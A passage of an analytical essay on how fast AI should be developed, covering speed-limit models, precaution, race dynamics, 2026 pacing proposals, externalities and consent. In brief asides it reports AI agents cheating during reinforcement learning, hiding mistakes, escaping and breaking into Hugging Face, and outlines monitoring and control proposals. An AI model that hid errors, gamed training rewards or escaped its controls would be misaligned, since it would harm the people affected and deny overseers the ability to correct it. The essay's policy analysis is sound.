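The economist Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn mainly from watching people use AI, faster adoption is generally better, because people discover problems sooner and can respond to them. In that case, waiting would yield the 9 in the example above rather than the 17.1.

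Some of the evidence on AI supports Gans. Hospitals could not have learned the effect of wrong AI suggestions on radiologists' judgement without letting radiologists use the tools, at least in an experiment. Researchers also could not have measured whether using AI makes doctors lose skills if no doctor had used it.

Gans also notes that uncertainty about regulation can discourage invention. He cites Galasso and Luo (2022), who found that patents for medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. This is a real loss, although the number of patents does not measure how many patients went without a useful implant.

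But people can learn from using a technology without everyone adopting it at once. Suppose 5% of hospitals try the technology in the example for a year, and any harm stays within those hospitals. The trial brings a benefit of 0.05 and an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and afterwards everyone knows the truth. The total is 0.05 − 0.5 + 17.1 = 16.65, which is nearly as good as learning the truth without any risk.

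If the harm can spread beyond the trial, the expected loss is the full 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the total falls to 7.15. This is less than the total of 10 from adopting the technology everywhere, because the trial carries the full risk but provides only a twentieth of the first year's benefit. Small trials are therefore an excellent way to learn about AI that reads scans, where an error harms one patient. They offer much less protection against an agent that could escape and attack other organisations, so its developer needs strong containment before the first trial.

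### An adaptive speed limit

People can learn about AI both by using it and by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both in one model. They assume that a technology is either good or bad, that nobody is sure which, and that society cannot reverse an expansion of its use. The developer also has more reason to take risks than the rest of society, because it keeps more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

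They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which works in three steps:

1. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it made the decision itself, given what it knows and the value of being able to stop later.
2. It makes that level the maximum. A developer may go more slowly but not faster, and pays no penalty for going right up to the limit.
3. The regulator revises the limit as it learns more. It can raise the limit after good news, or stop any further expansion after bad news.

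For example, a regulator might let ten hospitals give an agent control of their computer networks. If the agent worked well for a year, the regulator could allow 100 hospitals to use it. If the agent began hiding its mistakes, the regulator would keep the limit at ten until researchers understood why.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that within their model no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee than this limit, whatever the developer knows and however much it favours risk. A developer that chooses to go more slowly than the limit may know something bad that the regulator does not, or may want to keep its own options open. Since the developer is more willing to take risks than society is, any caution that suits the developer will suit society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, under some technical conditions, this is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never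 have a reason to abandon halfway. This matters because a developer may ignore a limit if it expects the regulator to give in later.

The model also applies when waiting gives researchers time to make a bad technology safe. But Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to decide how high the limit should be and who should set it. A regulator would also need a good way to measure how far a technology has expanded. The number of hospitals using it is easy to count but may not reflect the danger, because a single agent with many permissions could be more dangerous than a thousand that only draft letters.

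In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now looked premature, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and researchers had learned a great deal from them. The attack on Hugging Face a month later did limited damage, which is consistent with their view that people can learn from powerful systems without unacceptable harm. But a good outcome doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking, just as driving home drunk without an accident doesn't prove that it was safe.

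### What if nobody knows the odds?

A regulator who sets a speed limit on a technology needs at least a rough idea of how likely it is to be harmful, but estimates of the risk from AI range from well below 1% to tens of per cent. Many governments have adopted some form of the precautionary principle for risks this uncertain. Under the mild form they agreed at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, uncertainty does not justify delaying affordable measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stricter form forbids an activity until its supporters prove it safe.

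The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objected that the strict form of the precautionary principle forbids every available choice. A hospital can't prove that an AI scan reader is safe, but it can't prove that doing without one is safe either, because radiologists may then miss more tumours. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies with a similar point, that people will all die of other causes even if nobody builds it.

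Sunstein's objection to the strict form is convincing, but it does not mean all dangers deserve equal weight. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he accepted that when people cannot assign probabilities, it can make sense to avoid the worst possible outcome, provided this does not mean giving up too much. A two-year delay that prevented a real risk of extinction might meet that condition. A permanent ban is harder to defend this way because it could deny cures to every later generation.

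In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that when people know too little to rule out enormous losses, those losses can dominate a cost-benefit analysis even if they are very unlikely.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, and each disaster ten times as large is one-tenth as likely. Each size of disaster then adds 100 expected deaths, so the seven sizes from 1,000 to a billion deaths add up to 700. A government that planned only for the smallest disaster would overlook six-sevenths of the expected deaths. If each larger disaster were instead one-hundredth as likely, the total would be only about 111, and 100 of those deaths would come from the smallest disaster.

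In Weitzman's model, the possible losses have no upper limit, so the expected loss can grow without limit, and people would give up almost anything today to reduce the danger. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2011 that this result holds only under special assumptions about how likely extreme losses are and how people value them.

If we count only people alive today, their number limits the total loss AI could cause. The possible benefits may also be extreme. The planner in the last section accepts a 33% chance of extinction because her formula puts no limit on the value of wealth. Weitzman's argument therefore can't settle whether to build superintelligence. It does show that a government that studies only ordinary AI failures, because it has good data on them, could be ignoring most of the risk.

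### Has caution killed people?

People who want faster deployment often argue that caution kills people. Germany's retreat from nuclear power is one of the best-documented examples. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government sped up the closure of its nuclear plants. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant records to estimate what would have happened otherwise. They found that coal and gas power, together with imports, replaced most of the lost electricity, and they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

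In the version they published in 2022, they estimated the total cost at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from these deaths. The figures are uncertain because they depend on which plants would otherwise have run and how deadly a given amount of pollution is. Defenders of the closures can also argue that Germany should have shut its coal plants first, and that the policy removed a small risk of a terrible accident. But the economists concluded that the closures would have seemed worthwhile only if the government greatly overestimated that risk.

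Germany closed power stations that already worked, so its experience is a better warning against switching off useful AI systems than against delaying new ones. If a hospital gave up a good AI scan reader without enough radiologists to replace it, patients could die for much the same reason: people had compared the tool with perfect safety instead of with the likely alternative.

The painkiller Vioxx shows how haste can cause harm. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1999 after a fast-track review. A trial published in 2000 found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, which made Vioxx, suggested that the difference might be due to naproxen protecting the heart. Doctors kept prescribing Vioxx for almost four years, until another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and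 strokes compared with a placebo. Merck withdrew it in September 2004.

In 2005, David Graham of the Food and Drug Administration and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, many of them fatal. They applied the extra risk found in trials to the number of people who had taken the drug. Merck disputed the estimate. One benefit of Vioxx was that it caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen.

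The worst mistake with Vioxx was probably letting millions of people keep taking it after the first warning, before anyone had settled what the warning meant, rather than approving it. A speed limit on adoption could have stopped doctors from starting new patients on the drug until a further trial was complete. Patients who needed a painkiller that was easier on the stomach might have suffered in the meantime, but other painkillers were available.

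Doctors also had little chance of noticing the problem on their own. Heart attacks are common among older people, so an extra one does not stand out. An AI system that makes slightly worse decisions about thousands of patients could do similar damage without any single case looking suspicious. Learning from use works only if someone compares the people who use a system with those who do not.

Both mistakes could be corrected for people who had not yet been harmed. Germany could have built cleaner power stations sooner, and Merck could withdraw its drug. The two cases therefore help in deciding how fast hospitals should adopt new AI tools, but they are a poor guide to a launch that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to change the policy.

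## Can the benefits be kept while the most capable systems are slowed?

Most of the benefits researchers have measured so far come from systems already in use, so slowing the development of more capable ones need not take those benefits away. Proposals for keeping the benefits while reducing the danger include continuing to use today's models while slowing new ones, choosing AI that does one job or cannot act on its own, and limiting what AI systems can access, though each would mean giving up something different.

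### Keep today's models and slow new ones

If developers stopped improving frontier models for a year, radiologists could still use AI to read scans, programmers would still have coding assistants and Waymo's cars would keep driving. People could also learn to use existing models better. At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, clinical officers ignored much of an AI tool's mostly sound advice, and finding out why might help patients more than a newer model would.

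During a delay, society would go without the improvements the next model would have brought. The loss would be almost nothing for appointment letters. It could be large for medical research if Amodei is right about cures, though smaller if clinical trials are the bottleneck.

Slowing the most capable systems leaves two dangers in place. The first is that existing models can still misbehave. Inc. Russia reported that the models in the Hugging Face attack included GPT-5.6 Sol as well as a more powerful prototype. The second is dependence on systems already in use. A hospital that has dismissed its radiologists would depend just as much on its scan-reading software during a slowdown. It could use the time to train substitutes, but other hospitals could also use it to adopt the same software.

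### Choose AI that does one job, or AI that cannot act

AlphaFold is built for one task, predicting the shapes of proteins. Society could keep it, along with other specialised systems such as scan readers and driverless cars, even if it gave up general-purpose models altogether. It would lose help with writing, programming and the thousands of small tasks for which nobody would pay to build a separate tool. It would also lose Penda's assistant, which runs on a general-purpose model.

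Narrow systems can still be dangerous in the wrong hands. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported changing a drug-discovery model, which is about as narrow as AI gets, to search for poisons instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it suggested about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, though someone would still have had to make them.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who led the *International AI Safety Report*, wants to build AI systems that have broad knowledge but lack the ability to pursue goals. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would generate theories that might explain the available data and estimate how likely each theory is. The other would use those theories to answer questions with a probability. Asked whether a new drug will damage the liver, it might answer "30%". It would have no goal of getting the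 drug approved or having its advice followed.

A Scientist AI would be trained differently from an ordinary language model, which learns to imitate what people write, including their lies and attempts to persuade. The Scientist AI would learn to treat a sentence as evidence about the world and about the person who wrote it. If a company says on its website that its drug is harmless, the system should conclude that the company makes this claim, and then estimate separately whether the drug is harmless.

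A Scientist AI could keep much of AI's value for science and medicine, where people often want an explanation or a prediction. It could also check agents' proposed actions by estimating the chance of serious harm and blocking an action if that chance was too high. Suppose an agent proposes a batch of 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the checker blocks 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. On average, one harmful action would get through in every ten batches, and about 100 harmless actions per batch would have to wait for a person to review them.

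The main loss is autonomous work, such as repairing a program overnight, and companies may pay more for that than for answers. The restriction would also be easy to undo. A programmer could write a loop that asks the system which action is most likely to make a business profitable, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. The loop would be an agent even if the model had no goals. Bengio's 2025 proposal was a research plan, so it could not show that a Scientist AI would match ordinary models or that training would leave it without goals.

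### Limit access and keep a fallback

Hospitals and banks can also use the most capable models but restrict what the models can do without permission. Suppose an agent updates 1,000 patient records a day and saves clerks 10 minutes on each, or about 167 hours a day. If clerks spend 2 minutes checking each update, the hospital still saves 133 hours. If they check only the riskiest tenth, it saves 163 hours. The hospital keeps most of the benefit either way, but the second option requires it to be able to tell which updates are risky.

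Requiring human approval loses more of the benefit when that benefit depends on speed. A bank that makes a person approve every response to a cyberattack may respond too late. Maintaining a fallback also costs money for staff and practice.

Of the three approaches, only these precautions directly reduce dependence. They do little about an agent that escapes from its developer during training, because customers' rules don't apply at that stage. A hospital can adopt them without waiting for a law, whereas slowing the most capable systems requires cooperation among a few very competitive companies.

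### What did the companies propose in 2026?

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that pacing did not require anyone to stop training models, only to take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, much as some banking supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.
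2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Altman agreed within days but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that the work will be safe, before any reinforcement learning expected to make a frontier model much more capable. Reinforcement learning trains a model through rewards, and OpenAI's agents had learned to cheat during this stage. The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that the company had already paused some internal training. Later in September, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work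 on safety and security, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which outlined a possible law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its main demands:

- Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
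- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators work inside the companies.
- Companies wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

Anthropic had already begun to do some of this. It postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and promised to wait longer if its safety and security work had not progressed enough. It used the time to move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period.

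### How much would a waiting period slow things down?

The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. Amodei does not think today's models can build a successor without people, but he thinks they may be able to soon.

Suppose researchers must keep using their old model for w days after a new one is trained. If developing the next model would take 120 days with the old model, and the new one makes that research k times as fast, the work takes w + (120 − w) ÷ k days.

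| Speed with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 96 days | 99 days | 111 days |
| 5 times as fast | 24 days | 35 days | 84 days |
| 50 times as fast | 2 days | 16 days | 76 days |

The rule hardly slows researchers while AI gives them only modest help, but it slows them more as AI takes over more of the work. However fast the models become, people always have the waiting period to study each one before it helps build the next. Anthropic's 14 days would leave very little time for that. The rule exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety.

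On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Even a well-aligned system might escape human control if nobody could follow what it was doing. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Before crossing each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they could still monitor what their models do.

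OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely next words, so a lower number is better. Perplexity equals e^L, where L is the average prediction error that developers already forecast from computing power.

This is convenient, but developers cannot tell from L which dangerous abilities a model has. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the idea on 22 November and conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The article adds that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen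 to a company that broke it. Amodei's plan relies on law and OpenAI's on agreement among companies, so OpenAI's is quicker to start and much easier to abandon.

### Did development actually slow down?

AI companies showed little outward sign of slowing down in autumn 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, as Tech Trenches points out. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

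METR, whose researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the researchers believed help from AI explained much of the change. If that pace continued, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks and still make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.

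The pauses may still have slowed development despite these releases. Companies finish training a model well before they sell it, so a delay in November would affect products in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave up valuable time. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Outsiders can't easily check even that. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The delay was probably genuine, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. But the company had decided on the delay before Amodei presented it to the public as an example for others.

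### Would the rules protect today's leaders?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's rules would let established companies "close the club behind them", as Freedom Bunker paraphrased him. Large companies can afford the lawyers and auditors that regulation requires. A $20 million audit costs 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million.

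Altman said on a podcast that the difficulty was finding a way to slow down without shutting out competitors or appearing to collude, Inc. Russia reported. Donald Trump dismissed calls for strong regulation, arguing that it would bankrupt the companies that wanted it, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Whether Le Pogam is right depends on how lawmakers write the rules. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier. A legal wait designed the same way would hold back the leader and let a challenger catch up. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would base its audit requirements on a company's revenue and resources, which would spare small firms. Requiring every developer to get a licence before training a model would be much more likely to protect the leaders.

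Anthropic completed a record $81 billion share sale eleven days before Amodei's second essay, so it has an obvious interest in appearing responsible. That is a good reason to demand outside checks, but it doesn't affect whether a waiting period would work.

Other critics consider the proposals too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Representative Greg Casar replied to Amodei that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better, and he is working with Sanders on a bill to outlaw superintelligence.

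### What would customers give up?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much AI users would lose from pacing. Gan considers one AI company as it goes from an AI that can do all software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The company's computing power doubles every six months. At first, half of it goes to developing stronger models, 5% to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

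A catastrophe here means irreversible loss of control. State hazard comes from operating a model and adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model, whose behaviour nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capabilities advance rather than how long this takes. If H is the sum of the two hazards, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ.

Going more slowly is not enough. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that operating models adds 0.01 to H each month and that the whole advance adds 0.3.

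- Over 18 months, H is 0.18 + 0.3 = 0.48, and the risk is 38%.
- Over 36 months with no better safety methods, H is 0.36 + 0.3 = 0.66, and the risk rises to 48%.
- Over 36 months with safety research that halves both hazards throughout, H is 0.33, and the risk falls to 28%.

In this model, a company that spends the extra time serving customers therefore makes matters worse unless it also uses that time to gain safety knowledge.

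Gan proposes that the company promise to keep the hazard below about 1% a month and to reach each level of capability no more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake it. To keep both promises, it first devotes all its computing power to safety research. After a year it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

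In Gan's scenario, this strategy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers would receive nothing for the first two years and would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. The five-year loss is this small because services become much more valuable as computing power grows. If their value doubled every year, for example, customers who received nothing for the first 30 months would lose (2^2.5 − 1) ÷ (2^5 − 1), or about 15%, of the five-year total.

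The strategy behind the 8% figure would take away the existing benefits that most supporters of pacing want to keep, unless other companies went on providing them. For a hospital that depended on this company's model, better service in year four would hardly make up for the loss. In a gentler version, the company spends seven and a half months learning before it resumes development, and customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value, but this version assumes more productive safety research.

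The result depends on how productive that safety research is, which nobody has measured. The final model would need to be about 57 times safer than it would be without new safety knowledge, which means halving its hazard almost six times. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months if the company uses all its computing power for safety, so the research would take about 17 of the company's 30 months. If it were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and no plan could keep both promises.

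The other main figures are judgements too. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75% risk, the 18 months and the estimate that a rival would need a year to catch up. Many forecasters would start from a much lower risk. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the same strategy reduced the hazard in the same proportion, the risk would fall to about 0.6%. Customers would then give up the same services to reduce the risk by about 9 percentage points rather than 67.

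Gan's results also qualify Bostrom's advice to pause late, because a late pause cannot undo the risks people have already taken by building stronger models.

### Why might two careful rivals still race?

Gan's model represents the rival only as a deadline. It leaves out that real rivals respond to each other, and that each may hurry because it expects the other to.

Suppose two companies, A and B, want to build a powerful AI. The first to succeed wins a prize worth 100, and the other gets nothing. If they go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50. The risk of a catastrophe that harms both is 5% if both pace themselves and 15% if either of them races. These are the average results for A:

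| What the companies do | If a catastrophe costs each 100 | If it costs each 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 45 | 0 |
| A races, B paces | 85 | −50 |
| A paces, B races | −15 | −150 |
| Both race | 35 | −100 |

If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 35, although each would have got 45 if both had paced.

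If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, A does better by pacing as long as B does too. Racing while B paces is worth only 50 more to A in prize money, but it raises the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 100. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that restraint can be stable in this way when the expected loss from the added danger exceeds the advantage of being first.

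But if B is already racing, A should still race, because −100 is better than −150. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a more pessimistic model around this point. Once B is racing, A faces the same 15% danger whether it races or not, so racing is worth 50 more than pacing however great the harm from a catastrophe would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which rational competitors go ahead even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing, as in the bottom right corner of the table.

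Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not stop the race, because the winner still takes everything. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI paused work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Amodei cited the attack as one of his two reasons for pacing. Yet the companies kept releasing stronger models, according to a Washington Post report referenced in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

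The cancellation also depends on two strong assumptions. One is that the loser gets nothing, but so far AI companies have overtaken one another every few months, and those that fell behind have kept their customers. The other is that a second racer adds no danger. If the risk rose from 15% to more than 20% when both companies raced, A would do better in the right-hand column by pacing, even while B raced. Such an increase seems plausible, since two hurried projects have more chances to go wrong than one.

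Tan's remedies would change the payoffs. If the winner had to give 40 of its 100 to the loser, racing would be worth only 10 more than pacing when the rival races. An expected fine of more than 10 for unsafe deployment would then make pacing the better choice. Courts could enforce such rules on two American companies, but they could not easily make China share its prize or pay a fine, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

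### Could rivals check that the others had slowed down?

An agreement has a different purpose in each column of the table. If both sides believe a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, each wants to pace as long as the other does, so they mainly need reassurance. If they believe the loss would be 100, each has a reason to cheat, and the agreement needs penalties as well. So it matters a great deal that Trump called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax". Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times newspaper described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

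Computing power is the easiest thing to check. Frontier models need large data centres full of specialised chips. Gan cites research which found that inspectors could detect and monitor these data centres, and distinguish training from serving customers. Inspectors could probably tell whether a company had stopped training altogether, but they would find it harder to tell whether chips assigned to safety research were really being used for it. A monthly ceiling on risk would fit the danger best, but it would be the hardest rule to verify and enforce because assessors would have to estimate the danger itself.

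Evaluators inside the companies could help with the harder checks. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit them, but Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not been given the full access that employees have, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. A Chinese company would have even more reason to keep out American inspectors, as would an American company to keep out Chinese ones. Tan adds that verification may slow a race for years and then fail near the end, when one side is close enough to win by breaking the agreement.

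The United States could slow down somewhat without China's agreement by using up part of its lead. Amodei puts that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so Anthropic's six weeks used between an eighth and a quarter of it. But he hopes a slowdown will provide an extra year or two for safety research, which is longer than the whole lead. Getting that much time would require slowing China as well. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei supports limits on exports of advanced chips and stronger protection against model theft. These measures might lengthen the lead, but they could also make China less willing to negotiate.

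Lifland would first try to reach an agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to build superintelligence, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down. Even under that plan, hospitals could keep the models they already use.

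## Who gains, who bears the risk and who should decide?

An AI company and its customers share most of the immediate gain from a new model, but a catastrophe could also kill people who had never used one. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. If a paint factory lets its waste run into a river, for example, fishermen downstream may catch fewer fish. Because a company doesn't bear all of the harm it risks, it can benefit from taking a gamble that is bad for society as a whole.

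Suppose a company can launch an AI system that will probably earn it $20 billion and benefit its customers by another $20 billion. There is a 1% chance that the system will instead cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The company is worth $100 billion and cannot lose more than that, because it would go bankrupt.

- For the company, the launch is worth 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = $18.8 billion.
- For society as a whole, it is worth 0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −$60.4 billion.

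The company can correctly expect to profit as long as the risk of disaster is below about 17%, but society can expect to lose if the risk is above about 0.4%.

Courts cannot fully correct this afterwards, because a bankrupt company cannot pay $10 trillion. A government could instead charge the company in advance for the expected harm to everyone else, which is 1% of $9.9 trillion, or $99 billion. The company would then cancel the launch. If the risk were 0.1%, the charge would be $9.9 billion, and the company would pay it and launch, which would benefit society. But the government would need to know which risk estimate was right.

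Inventions can also help people who never pay for them. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their inventions since 1948. If the company's $20 billion were 2% of the total benefit, society would gain $1 trillion from a successful launch and could accept a risk of up to about 9%, which is much closer to the company's limit of 17% but still well below it. On the same figures, companies have too little reason to build safe systems whose benefits go mostly to other people.

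Executives would die in an extinction too, which gives them a reason for caution that the owners of the paint factory lack. But they may also be unusually willing to gamble because, as Bostrom notes, people who take part in a successful launch might gain exceptional profits and glory.

### Why might the old and the young disagree?

Bostrom argues that old, sick or poor people have reason to want superintelligence sooner than young, comfortable people do. Suppose a year of safety work cuts the risk of a fatal launch from 20% to 18%. Everyone's chance of surviving the launch then rises from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of 2.5%. An 85-year-old American has roughly a 9% chance of dying during that year, which outweighs the safety gain, so she is better off not waiting. Her 30-year-old grandson has less than a 0.2% chance of dying that year and should prefer to wait.

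Poverty also raises the risk of death a person should accept. Suppose a year of life after a successful launch would be worth 10 to anyone, and people would live no longer than they do now. Someone whose life is now worth 8 a year should accept a risk of up to 20%, while someone whose life is now worth 2 a year should accept up to 80%.

Many philosophers think a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. This can change the best launch date. For example, an early launch might give each of 20 old or sick people four more years of life on average and take two years from each of 80 young people. If every year counts equally, the total is 80 − 160 = −80 years, so it is better to wait. If a year counts three times as much for the old and sick, the total becomes 240 − 160 = 80, and the early launch is better.

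Bostrom therefore concludes that giving priority to the worst off probably favours an earlier launch. However, the answer depends on who counts as badly off:

| Who counts as badly off | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|
| People with few years left | Earlier |
| People who have lived few years so far | Pulls it later |
| People whose whole lives will be short | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
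| People who die before about 70 | Significantly later |

He rejects the last row's view that people gain little from living past 70. He cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a year of life they would trade for excellent health. Over two-thirds of them would part with no more than a month. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but the patients were judging their own lives. Someone could want very much to live to 90 and still think that a child's life should come first.

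### Do poor people benefit from AI now?

Bostrom reports that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. He takes this as a further reason for haste. But poor people have reason to hurry only if the benefits of superintelligence reach them, and he leaves aside which countries and individuals would gain most from it.

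So far, people in rich countries use AI more. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the global South. People who use AI also don't always benefit from it. In a study of 640 small-business owners in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of them an AI adviser and found no effect on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse.

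Other results are more encouraging. The AI tool at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi is cheap and improved clinical notes, though it did not measurably improve patients' health. In Nigeria, World Bank researchers found that secondary-school students who spent six weeks in after-school lessons with a chatbot and a teacher's guidance learned substantially more than students who had no extra lessons. The additional teaching time may explain part of that gain.

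The evidence within rich countries is also mixed. An AI assistant helped the least experienced customer-support workers most, but the employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen relative to that of other workers. Americans expect the gains to go mainly to high earners and technology companies. In a YouGov poll for The Economist, 64% doubted that the benefits would be widespread, according to Dataconomy.

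Even a treatment that works can take years to reach the poor. Doctors in rich countries began using effective combinations of HIV drugs in 1996. At the end of 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving them, roughly 2% of those who needed them. If cures from superintelligence spread as slowly, people in poor countries would face the full danger as soon as it launched but might die before the cures arrived. The argument for hurrying for their sake is therefore much stronger if someone has a plan and the money to bring them the benefits.

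### Can anyone consent for humanity?

A surgeon may not operate on someone without her consent, even if the operation would probably lengthen her life. By the same principle, a company may not expose billions of people to a risk of death because it believes the gamble is good for them. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies should have such power over humanity's future. Häggström demands the support of a solid majority of the world's population, which is a weaker condition than individual consent because a majority could still impose the risk on billions who had voted against it.

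Governments could hardly function if they needed everyone's consent to every risk. They license drivers without asking pedestrians, for example, although American drivers kill about 7,000 pedestrians a year. Delaying an advanced AI system also imposes risks without consent. A dying patient might accept a dangerous launch for the chance of a cure, but she cannot take that risk alone, so a government that postpones the launch decides for her.

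This reply is a convincing answer to a demand for unanimous consent, but it does not show that a company may decide by itself, because ordinary risks come with protections. Pedestrians can vote for lower speed limits and sue careless drivers, and most of them benefit from cars. Regulators also limit the danger a business may impose. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year as the most an industrial plant should impose on a member of the public. A 1% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times that limit.

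People who want to launch sooner can answer that a plant does not offer its neighbours centuries of extra life, and that dying while waiting for a cure is no better for the person than being killed by a machine. Many people nevertheless think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save her, and the law in most countries makes the same distinction. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas voters can end a delay they come to regret, though too late for patients who have already died.

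A democratic decision in one country would not secure the consent of everyone at risk. Americans, for example, make up about 4% of the world's population. Roughly 30% of people worldwide are children, who cannot vote but may have the most years to lose.

### What do people want?

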